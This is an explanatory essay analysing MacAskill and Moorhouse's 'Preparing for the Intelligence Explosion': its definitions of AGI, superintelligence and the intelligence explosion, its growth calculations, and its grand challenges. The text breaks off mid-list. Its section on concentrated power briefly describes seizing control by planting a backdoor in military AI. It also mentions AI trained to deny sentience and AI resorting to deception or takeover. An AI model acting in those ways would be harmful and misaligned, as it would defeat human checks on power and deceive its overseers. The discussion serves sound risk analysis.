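# How MacAskill and Moorhouse define superintelligence and the intelligence explosion

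## What the paper means by superintelligence and by an intelligence explosion

Superintelligence usually means artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical short period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to well beyond it. Both ideas are decades old, and neither has a settled definition. Writers differ on whether superintelligence means a single machine or a large population of machines, and on whether an intelligence explosion requires each generation of AI to build a better one.

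*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse wrote for the research nonprofit Forethought, argues that preparing for superintelligence takes more than solving alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that people who expect superintelligence commonly believe everything depends on alignment. These people think that if alignment fails, humanity loses control for good, and if it succeeds, the aligned AI solves all the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the second claim. They think AI that can replace human researchers would probably bring a century of technological progress in a decade, along with new weapons and new ways to seize power, some of which would arrive before any aligned superintelligence could help.

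Forethought published the paper on its website on 11 March 2025, and MacAskill and Moorhouse posted a preprint to arXiv on 17 June. The website text has since changed and is more cautious in places. In the preprint, AI that matches the best human researchers looks fairly likely "within the coming years". The web version, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), gives the timeframe as "within the coming decade or two". The sentence that comes closest to defining an intelligence explosion is the same in both.

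### AGI, the level with a definition

MacAskill and Moorhouse define only one level of AI ability, artificial general intelligence (AGI), and they do so in a footnote. Their definition follows the "Expert AGI" level in *Position: Levels of AGI* (2023), a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues. The paper grades AI systems on performance, meaning how well they do a task compared with people, and generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks they do that well. For general systems, the levels above zero are as follows.

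| Level | Performance | Name of a general system at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1, Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better | Emerging AGI |
| 2, Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Competent AGI |
| 3, Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Expert AGI (what MacAskill and Moorhouse call AGI) |
| 4, Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Exceptional AGI |
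| 5, Superhuman | Better than every human | Artificial superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of literate, fluent speakers. The tasks are non-physical and include learning new skills. This is a fairly high bar. Morris and colleagues place several well-known definitions of AGI one level lower, at Competent, including Shane Legg's idea of a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people typically do. A system could therefore meet Legg's definition without meeting MacAskill and Moorhouse's.

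The percentile makes the definition look more exact than it is. Morris and colleagues don't specify which tasks to include or what share of them a system must pass, though they expect the share to be very high but probably not all. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Google researchers still call for precise ways to measure progress, and they begin with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

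The bottom row of the table defines superintelligence, but MacAskill and Moorhouse do not use that definition, and they give no reason. It would have suited their argument poorly. A system reaches Level 5 by outperforming every human across a wide range of tasks by any margin, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse write of AI *far* smarter than humans. Morris and colleagues also compare the system with individual people, while most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's predictions are about AI compared with humans collectively.

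### Superintelligence in use

Neither version's main text defines superintelligence, nor do the preprint's 175 notes. Readers have to infer the meaning from context, and different passages imply rather different thresholds for what counts as superintelligence.

In the introduction, MacAskill and Moorhouse see a serious chance of "AI far smarter than humans" within ten years, and a few lines later they refer to people who expect "superintelligent AI". The two phrases seem to mean the same thing. But the evidence in the attached note is a forecast of something weaker. It comes from a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about the first *general* AI system, which has to pass a set of tests that includes a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners. In February 2025 the site's community expected this around mid-2030. A machine that can pass for a human for two hours need not be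 far smarter than humans. The forecast therefore supports the claim only if AI would not stay near human level for long, which MacAskill and Moorhouse don't argue until later.

MacAskill and Moorhouse set their highest bar when they discuss how far current trends might go. They imagine models that beat the smartest human researchers at research "in basically every important cognitive domain", which is close to Level 5 but restricted to research. They do not use the word "superintelligence" there or anywhere else in the section where they argue that technology will speed up.

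The lowest bar MacAskill and Moorhouse mention for superintelligent AI is in a passage on forecasting, where they write that it will produce forecasts and analysis whose quality "exceeds the average quality of an already high-quality human reference class". They are describing something superintelligent AI will be able to do, not a minimum for counting as superintelligent, and just before this they imagine AI outperforming the best human forecasters. It is still an odd ability to single out in AI far smarter than humans, since beating the average of a skilled group is roughly what Morris and colleagues call Competent, a level below MacAskill and Moorhouse's AGI.

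Elsewhere, MacAskill and Moorhouse use "superintelligence" to mean a later stage of AI development. When they ask which problems can wait, they worry that people might use AI "at some intermediate level of capabilities" to seize a country. Superintelligence could not then undo the damage, because the people who seized power would control it. This worry assumes a gap between useful AI and superintelligence. Another passage seems to ignore that gap. They suggest that a leading country should promise to share power "after achieving AGI", and in the next sentence they support the idea by pointing to "post-superintelligence abundance". They may expect superintelligence to follow AGI so quickly that the difference does not matter for a treaty, or they may be using the two words interchangeably there.

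MacAskill and Moorhouse also see limits to what superintelligence can do. Negotiating a treaty or building a new institution takes years, and they doubt that superintelligence would necessarily shorten this by much, because many decisions would still depend on the speed of human thought and on official schedules.

The looseness of the definition matters little for the claim about technology. In the comments on the forum announcement of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, someone who appears to be Moorhouse calls it implausible that AI will get no smarter than human level, but argues that technology would speed up even then, because the quantity of AI research would grow so much faster than the quantity of human research. That argument does not depend on superintelligence. The looseness matters more where MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss which problems to leave for aligned superintelligence,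 since the answer depends on what it could do.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the concept of superintelligence itself, so a tighter definition would not satisfy them. They argue that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between different kinds of being, let alone measurable on a single scale. They also argue that power, the ability to change one's surroundings, is what matters, not intelligence, and that people have gained power through knowledge and tools while their brains have hardly changed. If they are right, we learn little by comparing AI with unaided humans and should compare it with people who have AI among their tools.

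The best reply is that much of MacAskill and Moorhouse's case does not need a scale of intelligence. Their working measure is *AI research effort*, the research-relevant thinking of all running AI systems, counted as the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. AI reaches parity with humans when it adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. Because this measures output, someone who denies that "smarter" means anything across species can still use it, by asking how many people a laboratory would have to hire to replace its AI.

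The reply does not settle the point about tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse count the researchers who would be necessary "absent frontier AI", so their baseline is people without the best tools. Morris and colleagues suggest that whether to let the humans use tools in a comparison may depend on the task. The count is also the same whether AI replaces researchers or makes the existing ones far more productive. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept that parity will come and still expect humans to be in charge of very good tools. The remaining disagreement is over whether AI will do research on its own, and whether a great deal of research leads to a great deal of power. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that it leads to power when they warn of a takeover "by whoever controls superintelligence", but counting researchers does not establish this.

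### The intelligence explosion

MacAskill and Moorhouse come closest to defining the intelligence explosion in their conclusion. They write that the best models "would surpass the smartest humans, then larger groups of humans", while billions of running copies of AI, some powerful and some not, would take up thousands of different roles in society. They call this "an intelligence explosion".

That sentence conflates three things: the ability of the best model compared with the best human, the collective ability of AI compared with groups of people, and how widely AI has spread.

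MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument relies mainly on the collective part, which they illustrate with numbers. Their illustration starts with AI equivalent to 100,000 expert human researchers, and the total doubles repeatedly. It passes the roughly ten million people who work as researchers today after a little under seven doublings, and all eight billion humans after a little over sixteen. They estimate that the AI population that available computing power could support is growing about 25-fold a year. At that rate, the first milestone would take about a year and a half and the second about three and a half years. No single AI needs to be cleverer than a good human scientist for this to happen. The sentence in the conclusion describes "models" surpassing groups of humans, but in the illustration a population of AIs does so, and that population can consist largely of copies.

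The spread of AI depends on what people do with the technology, not just on what it can do. Morris and colleagues argue that AGI should be defined by what a system can do, not by whether anyone has deployed it. AGI in MacAskill and Moorhouse's sense could therefore exist unused in a laboratory, but an intelligence explosion, read literally, requires AI to be put to use. Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with MacAskill and Moorhouse most plainly about this spread, since they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, at the pace people and organisations adapt.

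MacAskill and Moorhouse probably don't mean AI's spread across society as a strict condition. If a company ran the equivalent of a hundred million excellent researchers in secret, AI would not have spread across society, but they would surely still call it an intelligence explosion. A small group with that much research capacity is the sort of thing they worry about. They seem to expect spread to accompany the rest, not to require it.

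The sentence opens with "Either way" because it covers two futures that MacAskill and Moorhouse have just described. In one, AI improvement slows to half its present rate, yet AI can still overtake all human researchers and then grow by another factor of a million, all within a decade. In the other, AI models become AI researchers themselves and progress speeds up. MacAskill and Moorhouse count both as an intelligence explosion, so their definition doesn't require accelerating growth or AI that improves itself. Many people have taken those two features to be the whole idea since the statistician I. J. Good coined the phrase in 1965. The slower future is explosive in comparison with human research effort, which grows by about 4% a year.

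MacAskill and Moorhouse do not use this wide sense everywhere. When discussing slowing things down, they suggest that faster work on algorithms now would leave less room for improvement once the explosion starts, so the software feedback loop (AI improves AI software, and the better AI then improves it further) would run out sooner. This makes sense only if the explosion includes such a loop. It is probably best to take the wide sense as their official one, since they chose it for the summary of their case, and to treat self-improvement as the version they think would be most abrupt.

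MacAskill and Moorhouse think there will probably be an intelligence explosion this century, and that it could well start in the next ten years. In Forethought's newsletter summary, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they add that the faster technological progress itself may begin before the end of the 2020s.

### The technology and industrial explosions

MacAskill and Moorhouse distinguish the intelligence explosion from two other explosions that they expect to follow from it. A technology explosion is "a large and sustained increase in society's rate of technological progress", where "technological progress" includes scientific and other intellectual advances. An industrial explosion is "a rapid and sustained increase in the rate of society's industrial expansion". They define both as increases in a rate, but they give no such definition of the intelligence explosion and only describe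 who overtakes whom.

The supply of skilled researchers has long limited technological progress, and AI research effort in effect adds to that supply. If it adds enough, technology, including robotics, advances faster. In today's factories, human labour limits what extra machines can achieve, because somebody has to run them. Once AI and dextrous robots can do nearly all skilled human work, that limit disappears, and factories can make the parts for more factories, robots and power plants. MacAskill and Moorhouse think industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months. They cite fruit flies, which can double their biomass in less than a week, as a sign that complicated physical things can multiply even faster. More power plants and chips would in turn allow more AI, so the industrial explosion would speed up the intelligence explosion that started it.

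MacAskill and Moorhouse use "industrial expansion" to mean growth in physical goods, buildings and infrastructure, not in gross domestic product (GDP). The two don't always grow together. American farming became far more productive during the twentieth century but shrank to under 1% of GDP, because people do not eat much more when food gets cheaper.

Separate terms are useful because one explosion may not lead to the next. If millions of AI scientists have to wait for slow drug trials and scarce laboratory equipment, an intelligence explosion might produce only a modest technology explosion. If science advances quickly but robots stay clumsy and expensive, industry would lag behind technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse think experiments and equipment are unlikely to hold technology back that much, but a critic could accept the intelligence explosion and dispute the other two. MacAskill and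 Moorhouse also say that a technology explosion would be enough to produce most of the challenges that concern them, even without an industrial explosion.

### When would it start?

Governments and companies might not notice an intelligence explosion if each step looks small. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore suggest that people agree in advance on a "trigger point" that marks its start. Their example is the moment when AI has automated 50% of the labour of machine learning researchers.

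This proposed convention does not match the description in their conclusion, because AI could take over the routine half of the work, and the trigger point would then be reached while the smartest humans were still well ahead of any model. It fits better with their idea of parity. Suppose AI takes over half of what machine learning researchers used to do, at negligible cost, and the researchers put all their time into the other half, which they now finish twice as fast. If research needs the two halves in fixed proportions, the field's output doubles. Doubling the number of human researchers would have the same effect if nobody duplicated anyone else's work. On those idealised assumptions, the trigger point is parity within one field.

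It would also be hard to tell when the trigger point had been reached. Suppose an AI company reports that its models lead a quarter of its research and development, under human supervision. This would not show that the company was halfway to the trigger point, because the two percentages would measure different things.

As a measure of automated labour, the figure is too high in one respect, because people would still contribute to the quarter of the work that AI leads. It is too low in another, because AI would presumably also do much of the work that people lead. A single company may also be well ahead of the field, whereas the trigger point is about machine learning researchers in general.

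The percentage also needs a baseline. When AI makes experiments cheap, a laboratory runs many that no human would have bothered with, which raises AI's share of the work without replacing anybody's labour. So "50%" could mean half of what researchers did before AI arrived or half of everything done now, and a laboratory might pass the second mark long before the first. If governments agreed on the percentage without specifying the baseline, they would end up arguing over whether the explosion had begun, which is the argument MacAskill and Moorhouse wanted to settle early.

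## A century of technological progress in a decade

Most of MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument depends on the claim that AI would compress a century of technological progress into a decade. They use "a century" both to picture history running ten times faster and to mean an amount of productivity growth, which they define in a footnote. Their calculations use the second sense.

### The compressed century

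MacAskill and Moorhouse ask the reader to imagine that all the discoveries, inventions and ideas of the century from 1925 to 2025 had arrived in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, the first nonstop flight across the Pacific takes place in late 1925 and the moon landing in mid-1929. The first test of an atomic bomb comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

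If people's thoughts and conversations also ran ten times faster, history would take the same course, only sooner. Problems arise because some things don't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore offer another version, in which the century lasts its normal length but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They then ask what it would be like if everything one might expect by 2125, at the past century's pace, happened in a single decade.

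MacAskill and Moorhouse's list of the past century's developments includes penicillin and deep learning, but also decolonisation, second-wave feminism, fascism and existentialism. For their calculations, they use total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labour and capital. A century of progress in this sense is a hundred years of TFP growth at about 1.25% a year, enough to multiply TFP by about 3.5. This measure leaves out most of the political and philosophical developments on the list. A new theory of justice does not raise TFP, nor does a theorem in pure mathematics until somebody finds a use for it.

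If the calculation is right, a decade could contain a century of productivity growth. That doesn't mean it would also contain a century of political ideas, because those have to spread among people, whom MacAskill and Moorhouse expect to stay slow.

### How fast AI research effort would grow

MacAskill and Moorhouse multiply two trends to estimate how fast AI research effort would grow once it matched human research effort. Running an AI model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year. In late 2022, GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), and less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04. The computing hardware available for running AI also grows about 2.5-fold a year. Together, these trends would let the world run about 25 times as many copies each year as the year before. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that research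 effort grows in proportion to the number of copies, though they acknowledge that "there is room for disagreement here".

At that rate, AI research effort would catch up with human effort abruptly. A year before parity, AI would add only about 4% to human research effort, roughly as much as a year's growth in the human workforce. A year after parity, total research effort would be about 26 times the human level.

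The tenfold fall in running costs is the shakier of the two trends. MacAskill and Moorhouse support it with the growth of effective training compute, which is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. Training runs grow 4.5-fold a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows more than tenfold. They write that doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model of a given ability. But their footnote ends with a weaker rule for language models, under which halving the running cost takes four times the effective compute. Tenfold growth would then make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run each year, and AI research effort would grow about eightfold, not 25-fold. The price data support the higher figure, although prices can also fall because companies accept thinner margins.

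However, the 25-fold estimate excludes gains from improving models after their main training, such as teaching them to use tools or reason at length. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that including these would raise it to 75-fold. The estimate also assumes that developers use all progress to run more copies and none to build smarter ones. That is unlikely to be the best use of it, since in some fields exceptional human researchers are hundreds of times more productive than their colleagues.

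MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect present trends to last through the decade after parity. They think training runs can grow about another 10,000-fold before reaching limits on electricity and other inputs. They therefore describe two ways the decade could go.

| | Trend in early 2025 | Conservative decade | Aggressive decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | 4.5x a year | No growth | 2x a year |
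| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x a year | 2.5x a year | 5x a year |
| Hardware for running AI | 2.5x a year | 2x a year | 2.5x a year |
| AI research effort | At least 25x a year | 5x a year | 25x a year |
| Growth over ten years | | About 10^7 | About 10^14 |

In the conservative projection for the decade, training runs have stopped growing by the time AI reaches parity and there is no software feedback loop, but research effort still grows ten million-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse later give this projection as "ten billion-fold", a thousand times the figure in their table. This is probably a slip, since their upper projection does match the table, and it also appears in the web version. The difference doesn't affect their conclusion, because they compare the projection with a requirement of only 10,000-fold.

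### How much research the century requires

To turn research effort into technological progress, MacAskill and Moorhouse use a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here, A is the level of technology, S is the number of researchers and α is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ to 0.75 and β to 2.4, following the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues.

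The exponent λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. At 0.75, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only about 30 times faster. The exponent β accounts for easy ideas being found first, which makes progress harder as technology advances. With λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4, each doubling of technology means the world needs about nine times as many researchers to keep progress at the same rate. This fits the historical record, since the effective number of researchers has risen about 20-fold since 1930 while technology has advanced at a roughly constant pace. If the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technological growth settles at 0.75 × 4% ÷ 2.4, which is the 1.25% a year used to define a century of progress.

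For progress to run ten times faster for ten years, S has to jump immediately by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. It then has to grow ten times faster than before, at 40% a year, because ideas also get harder to find ten times faster. Ten years of 40% growth multiplies S by about 29, so the total increase is a factor of roughly 620 (21.5 × 29).

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a mistake in the footnote where they calculate this. They raise 1 + λg/β to the tenth power, where g is the growth rate of the number of researchers, but they should raise 1 + g, or 1.40. The term they wrote is the growth factor of technology, 1.125, and would give a total of only about 70-fold. They use 140% in the next step, so the 620 is correct.

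The research workforce could not grow 21.5-fold overnight. MacAskill and Moorhouse find that if growth is steady, research effort has to double every year, or grow about 1,000-fold over the decade. This is about right if the decade starts when AI research effort matches human effort, so that total effort is already twice the human level. If total effort starts at the human level, yearly doubling would produce only about 80 years of progress.

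Ten million-fold growth is far more than enough to produce a century of progress in a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would raise technology to about 50 times its starting level, which they equate to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. Solving the equation gives between 280 and 315 years, depending on the starting level and the size of the time steps. They add, correctly, that a much smaller increase would be enough. Growth of about 3,200-fold, which is half as many powers of ten, still gives roughly a century of progress.

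The value of λ is partly guesswork. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite research suggesting that it could be closer to 1 for AI, because part of the apparent duplication among human researchers is actually a fall in their average ability as the profession expands. One might not put much weight on this for AI, since copies of one model may all have the same idea at the same time. But even λ = 0.5, with β adjusted to fit the same history, raises the requirement only to about 2,900-fold.

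### Experiments and equipment

The calculation so far assumes that research consists only of thinking. Researchers also need laboratories, and they have to wait for cells to grow and patients to recover. The objection that these constraints would slow AI research threatens the claim more than any choice of λ does.

MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into thinking, with a weight of 0.7, and physical labour and equipment, with a weight of 0.3. The 0.7 comes from the share of American research spending that goes on labour. If physical inputs don't grow at all, fitting a century of progress into a decade requires thinking to jump about 80-fold at the start and then grow 57% a year, a total increase of about 7,400-fold. They allow for 10,000-fold in the main text. Their conservative scenario for the decade easily exceeds this, and the equation gives about 170 years of progress. But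 the margin is smaller than it seems, because the figure drops to just over a century if the weaker rule about running costs also holds.

A bigger problem is the form of the equation, which allows enough thinking to make up for any shortage of equipment. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input replaces another, and the equation sets it at 1. Below 1, the scarce input eventually caps output, however much of the other there is. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, makes this a central point of its 2025 essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It cites an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and argues that a value this low would stop AI-driven software progress within a tenfold gain in efficiency.

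If that figure applied to research in general and physical inputs stayed fixed, even unlimited thinking would raise effective research effort only about 17-fold, which is less than the initial jump that tenfold progress requires. The decade would then contain at most about 40 years of progress, instead of 170. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so the manufacturing figure is only a warning that the result depends heavily on this number.

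MacAskill and Moorhouse consider one such alternative, which they credit to the economist Phil Trammell. If AI researchers do the easily divided tasks first, additional researchers become less and less useful, until everyone is waiting for experiments that have to happen in sequence. They model this by making the growth rate of technology proportional to the logarithm of research effort. Increasing that effort ten million-fold then produces growth of 19.6% a year, against a target of 15% (here they use a baseline of 1.5%). They concede that "the case no longer seems clear", especially since this version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The case is weaker than they concede, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the *end* of the decade, and the ten years produce about 70 years of progress in total, short of a century.

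They nevertheless conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, mainly because overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one. Medicine and particle physics could make no progress while mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy biology advanced quickly. Mathematics, which needs no laboratory, has since moved in that direction. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief* that AI plays a growing role in mathematics papers.

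The reply is more convincing for progress in the broad sense than for TFP. A proof counts as an intellectual advance immediately, but it may not raise productivity for decades. MacAskill and Moorhouse also note that a sector can shrink as it becomes more productive, so TFP growth is not simply the average of progress in each field. A decade that produced a century's worth of new mathematics and ten years' worth of new medicine would be remarkable, but it probably would not produce a century's worth of TFP growth.

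They also reply that if experiments are scarce, it becomes worthwhile to devote the equivalent of millions of years of human thought to choosing the best ones and analysing the results. They add that investors would have strong reasons to pay for more laboratories, and that AI could direct human workers in them until robots took over. This seems right, so it is too pessimistic to assume that physical inputs stay fixed for a decade. How much too pessimistic depends on how fast people can build laboratories, and more analysis would not shorten a five-year drug trial to six months.

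Epoch AI also disputes the equation's assumption that all TFP growth comes from researchers, calling it "unsupported". It estimates that TFP in the United States grew about 0.8% a year from 1988 to 2022, with only half of that growth coming from research and development and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job. If research accounts for only half of TFP growth, making it ten times as productive would speed up that growth about 5.5-fold. A tenfold speed-up would require research to contribute 19 times as much as it does now.

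Epoch AI does expect much faster economic growth, possibly tenfold or more. It thinks most of this will come from AI doing ordinary jobs, partly because research is harder to automate than it looks. Of 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job, its staff judged that only six needed abstract reasoning alone. AI that could do the other eight could do most other work too, so widespread automation would come before scientific progress sped up.

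Epoch AI's evidence from 2025 included the observation that coding tools had already automated part of research without any dramatic acceleration, which is now out of date. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR guessed AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

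Bottlenecks also matter in the argument over that 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more computing power for their experiments. Counting this extra computing power brings AI's share below half. Tadepalli uses an equation of the same form as MacAskill and Moorhouse's, with a weight of 0.55 on research labour and 0.45 on computing power. If we replace 0.7 with 0.55 in their equation and again hold the other input fixed, we get about 120 years of progress in the conservative decade.

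### The inputs since 2025

The hardware estimate has held up. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, the rate MacAskill and Moorhouse assumed for the computing capacity used to run AI.

Algorithms may be improving faster than MacAskill and Moorhouse thought. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. They then compared models of different sizes that shared a training recipe, to see how much extra computing power improves ability. From this they estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year, compared with MacAskill and Moorhouse's threefold.

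The threefold figure covers only the main phase of training, whereas the sixfold estimate is based on test scores, which also reflect improvements made afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow another factor of three for those later improvements, so the sixfold estimate falls between their narrow figure and their ninefold total. The estimate is also very uncertain, because Ho and colleagues get anything from no improvement to 50-fold a year depending on the family of models.

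In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found slower progress. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains come to a little under a doubling each year. The tests were tiny by industry standards, and many improvements help only in large training runs, so the true figure for leading models is probably higher.

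Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have contributed most of the recent growth in ability. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were the most capable of their time. MacAskill and Moorhouse put GPT-4, from early 2023, at about 2 × 10^25. If training runs had kept growing 4.5-fold a year, they would have passed 10^27 by 2026. Anthropic evidently made a lot of progress without that growth, which makes it easier to believe the conservative scenario, in which training runs stop growing for the decade. Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so Anthropic's progress is not evidence that thinking alone is enough.

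If training runs stop growing, algorithms may also improve more slowly. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that saves 10% in a small training run but makes a very large one four times as efficient. With designs like this, some of the measured progress in algorithms comes from larger runs and would fade if runs stopped growing. Davidson thinks the distortion is small, guessing that companies measure their progress every few months and that run sizes change little in that time. But the conservative scenario assumes that algorithms keep improving 2.5-fold a year through a decade without growth in training runs. If algorithms stopped improving altogether, hardware growth of 2x a year would still multiply AI research effort about 1,000-fold over the decade, just enough for a century of progress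 if laboratories and experiments never slowed research.

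## Grand challenges and what they require of the definitions

MacAskill and Moorhouse care about a compressed century mainly because of the decisions people would have to make during it. They call the developments behind the most important of these decisions *grand challenges*, and describe these challenges in three ways that don't quite match.

The paper's abstract describes grand challenges as developments that raise "consequential and hard-to-reverse decisions, in rapid succession". The section that lists them describes them as developments "whose handling significantly affects the value of present and future life". A footnote gives the exact definition, which is that decisions about how to handle the development change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1%. That percentage is a share of the difference in value between immediate, painless human extinction and a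 civilisation in which everyone is perfectly moral and works together for the best outcome.

Only the abstract mentions speed or irreversibility. For anyone who thinks the future will be long, the footnote covers irreversibility indirectly, because a mistake that people can undo in ten years hardly affects the value of the next million years. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also want the definition to work for someone who cares only about the next few decades, and for that person a ten-year mistake could easily count. Leaving speed out of the footnote seems right, since they say society has faced grand challenges before and will face many more even without an intelligence explosion. The abstract is probably best read as describing what grand challenges would be like during an explosion.

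### The 0.1% threshold

MacAskill and Moorhouse contrast grand challenges with the narrower concept of existential risk, which the philosopher Toby Ord defines in *The Precipice* (2020) as a risk that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Their concept includes moderate losses, such as a totalitarian regime permanently seizing 1% of all resources. It also depends on what is probable rather than what is possible. Under a stable global dictatorship, humanity might keep its potential because a revolution could still succeed, but lose most of its expected value because success is very unlikely. Finally, the concept doesn't assume that the long-term future matters.

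The definition of a grand challenge is narrower than that of an existential risk in one respect, which MacAskill and Moorhouse don't mention. Suppose we expect the future to reach 20% of the way up the scale. Extinction would then lose us that 20%, so a decision has to change the chance of extinction by at least half a percentage point to reach the threshold. An asteroid with a one in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity would be an existential risk but not a grand challenge, even if people could certainly deflect it.

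On the same assumption, if the regime that seizes 1% of resources wastes them, and value is proportional to resources, the loss is 1% of 20%, or 0.2% of the scale. Decisions that change the chance of the seizure by 60 percentage points then pass the test, because they change expected value by 0.12%, while a 40-point change fails at 0.08%.

The 20% is higher than MacAskill's own later estimates imply. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80%, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If we take 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is about 8% of the best feasible value, and the regime could waste at most 0.08%. Even if survival were certain, the loss would stay below 0.1%. On these estimates, the example he and Moorhouse chose to illustrate a moderate grand challenge isn't one, unless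 the regime does something worse than waste what it seizes.

Opportunities meet the threshold much more easily on these numbers. Raising the value of futures in which humanity survives from 10% to 12.5% of the best future's value would add 2% of the scale, twenty times what is required. MacAskill and Moorhouse count opportunities, including the chance to share enormous new wealth widely, as grand challenges.

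No one could apply this test precisely in practice. It uses the probabilities that an idealised observer would assign at the time, together with the correct values or, if there are none, the values we would hold on reflection. MacAskill advises people to assume they have almost no idea what the best futures look like, which makes the top of the scale hard to place. The bottom is uncertain too. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not rebuild civilisation.

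Whether a development passes the test also depends on how developments are grouped. Two new weapons that each change expected value by 0.06% fail separately but may pass if they are counted as a single development called "new weapons". MacAskill and Moorhouse don't calculate a figure for any of the challenges they list. The threshold still shows the order of magnitude they have in mind, but it can't settle whether a borderline problem belongs on the list.

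### Concentrated power and digital minds

The list of grand challenges covers AI takeover, highly destructive technologies, concentration of power, the lock-in of values, AI agents and digital minds, space governance, new competitive pressures, disruption to collective reasoning, abundance, and "unknown unknowns".

Power is hard to concentrate today partly because even a dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI that ran the army, the police and the bureaucracy would remove this check if it obeyed the dictator. People without an army could take control of one by planting a backdoor in a military's AI, or could build a robot army during an industrial explosion.

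Economic growth could concentrate power without a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which two economies follow the same growth curve, e^(t²), but one is a unit of time ahead. The leading economy is e^(2t+1) times as large as the other, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and 150 times at t = 2. With ordinary exponential growth, the same head start would keep the ratio constant.

Such a lead may be hard to reverse even if it isn't permanent at first. A government that is secure for ten years can use that time to secure itself for the next twenty, and then the next forty. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity" and thinks the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology to hold power indefinitely.

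Digital minds pose a different problem, because nobody knows which AI systems, if any, would be conscious. Their behaviour may be weak evidence, since companies will want companions that act as if they have feelings but will also have reasons to train AI to deny being sentient or to say that it enjoys serving people. Even if we knew some systems were conscious, it would be unclear what to do. One vote per running copy would give most political power to whichever AI copied itself fastest. Giving AI more freedom could make a takeover easier, or make deception and violence less attractive by giving AI legitimate ways to pursue its goals.

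In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill expects almost all future beings to be digital. If they can be well or badly off, setting lasting rules for their treatment would be one of the clearest examples of a grand challenge.

The grand challenges don't depend on an intelligence explosion. *Preparing despite uncertainty*, a response to MacAskill and Moorhouse on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that they will appear in weaker but still dangerous forms even if AGI doesn't arrive this decade. An explosion would bring them sooner and closer together, while human decisions would stay slow. The US Food and Drug Administration, for example, must announce its advisory meetings at least 15 days ahead, and it held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results. If technology advanced ten times faster, as much would change during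 those 15 days as now changes in five months.

The number of challenges that arrive at once matters as well as their speed, because a solution to one can worsen another. Merging all AGI development into a single project might stop companies from cutting corners on safety, but it would also give that project a great deal of power.

### Why not leave the rest to superintelligence?

MacAskill and Moorhouse spell out the view that everything depends on alignment as a sceptic's argument against preparing for the other challenges now.

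1. Apart from alignment, the challenges will arise only after superintelligence exists.
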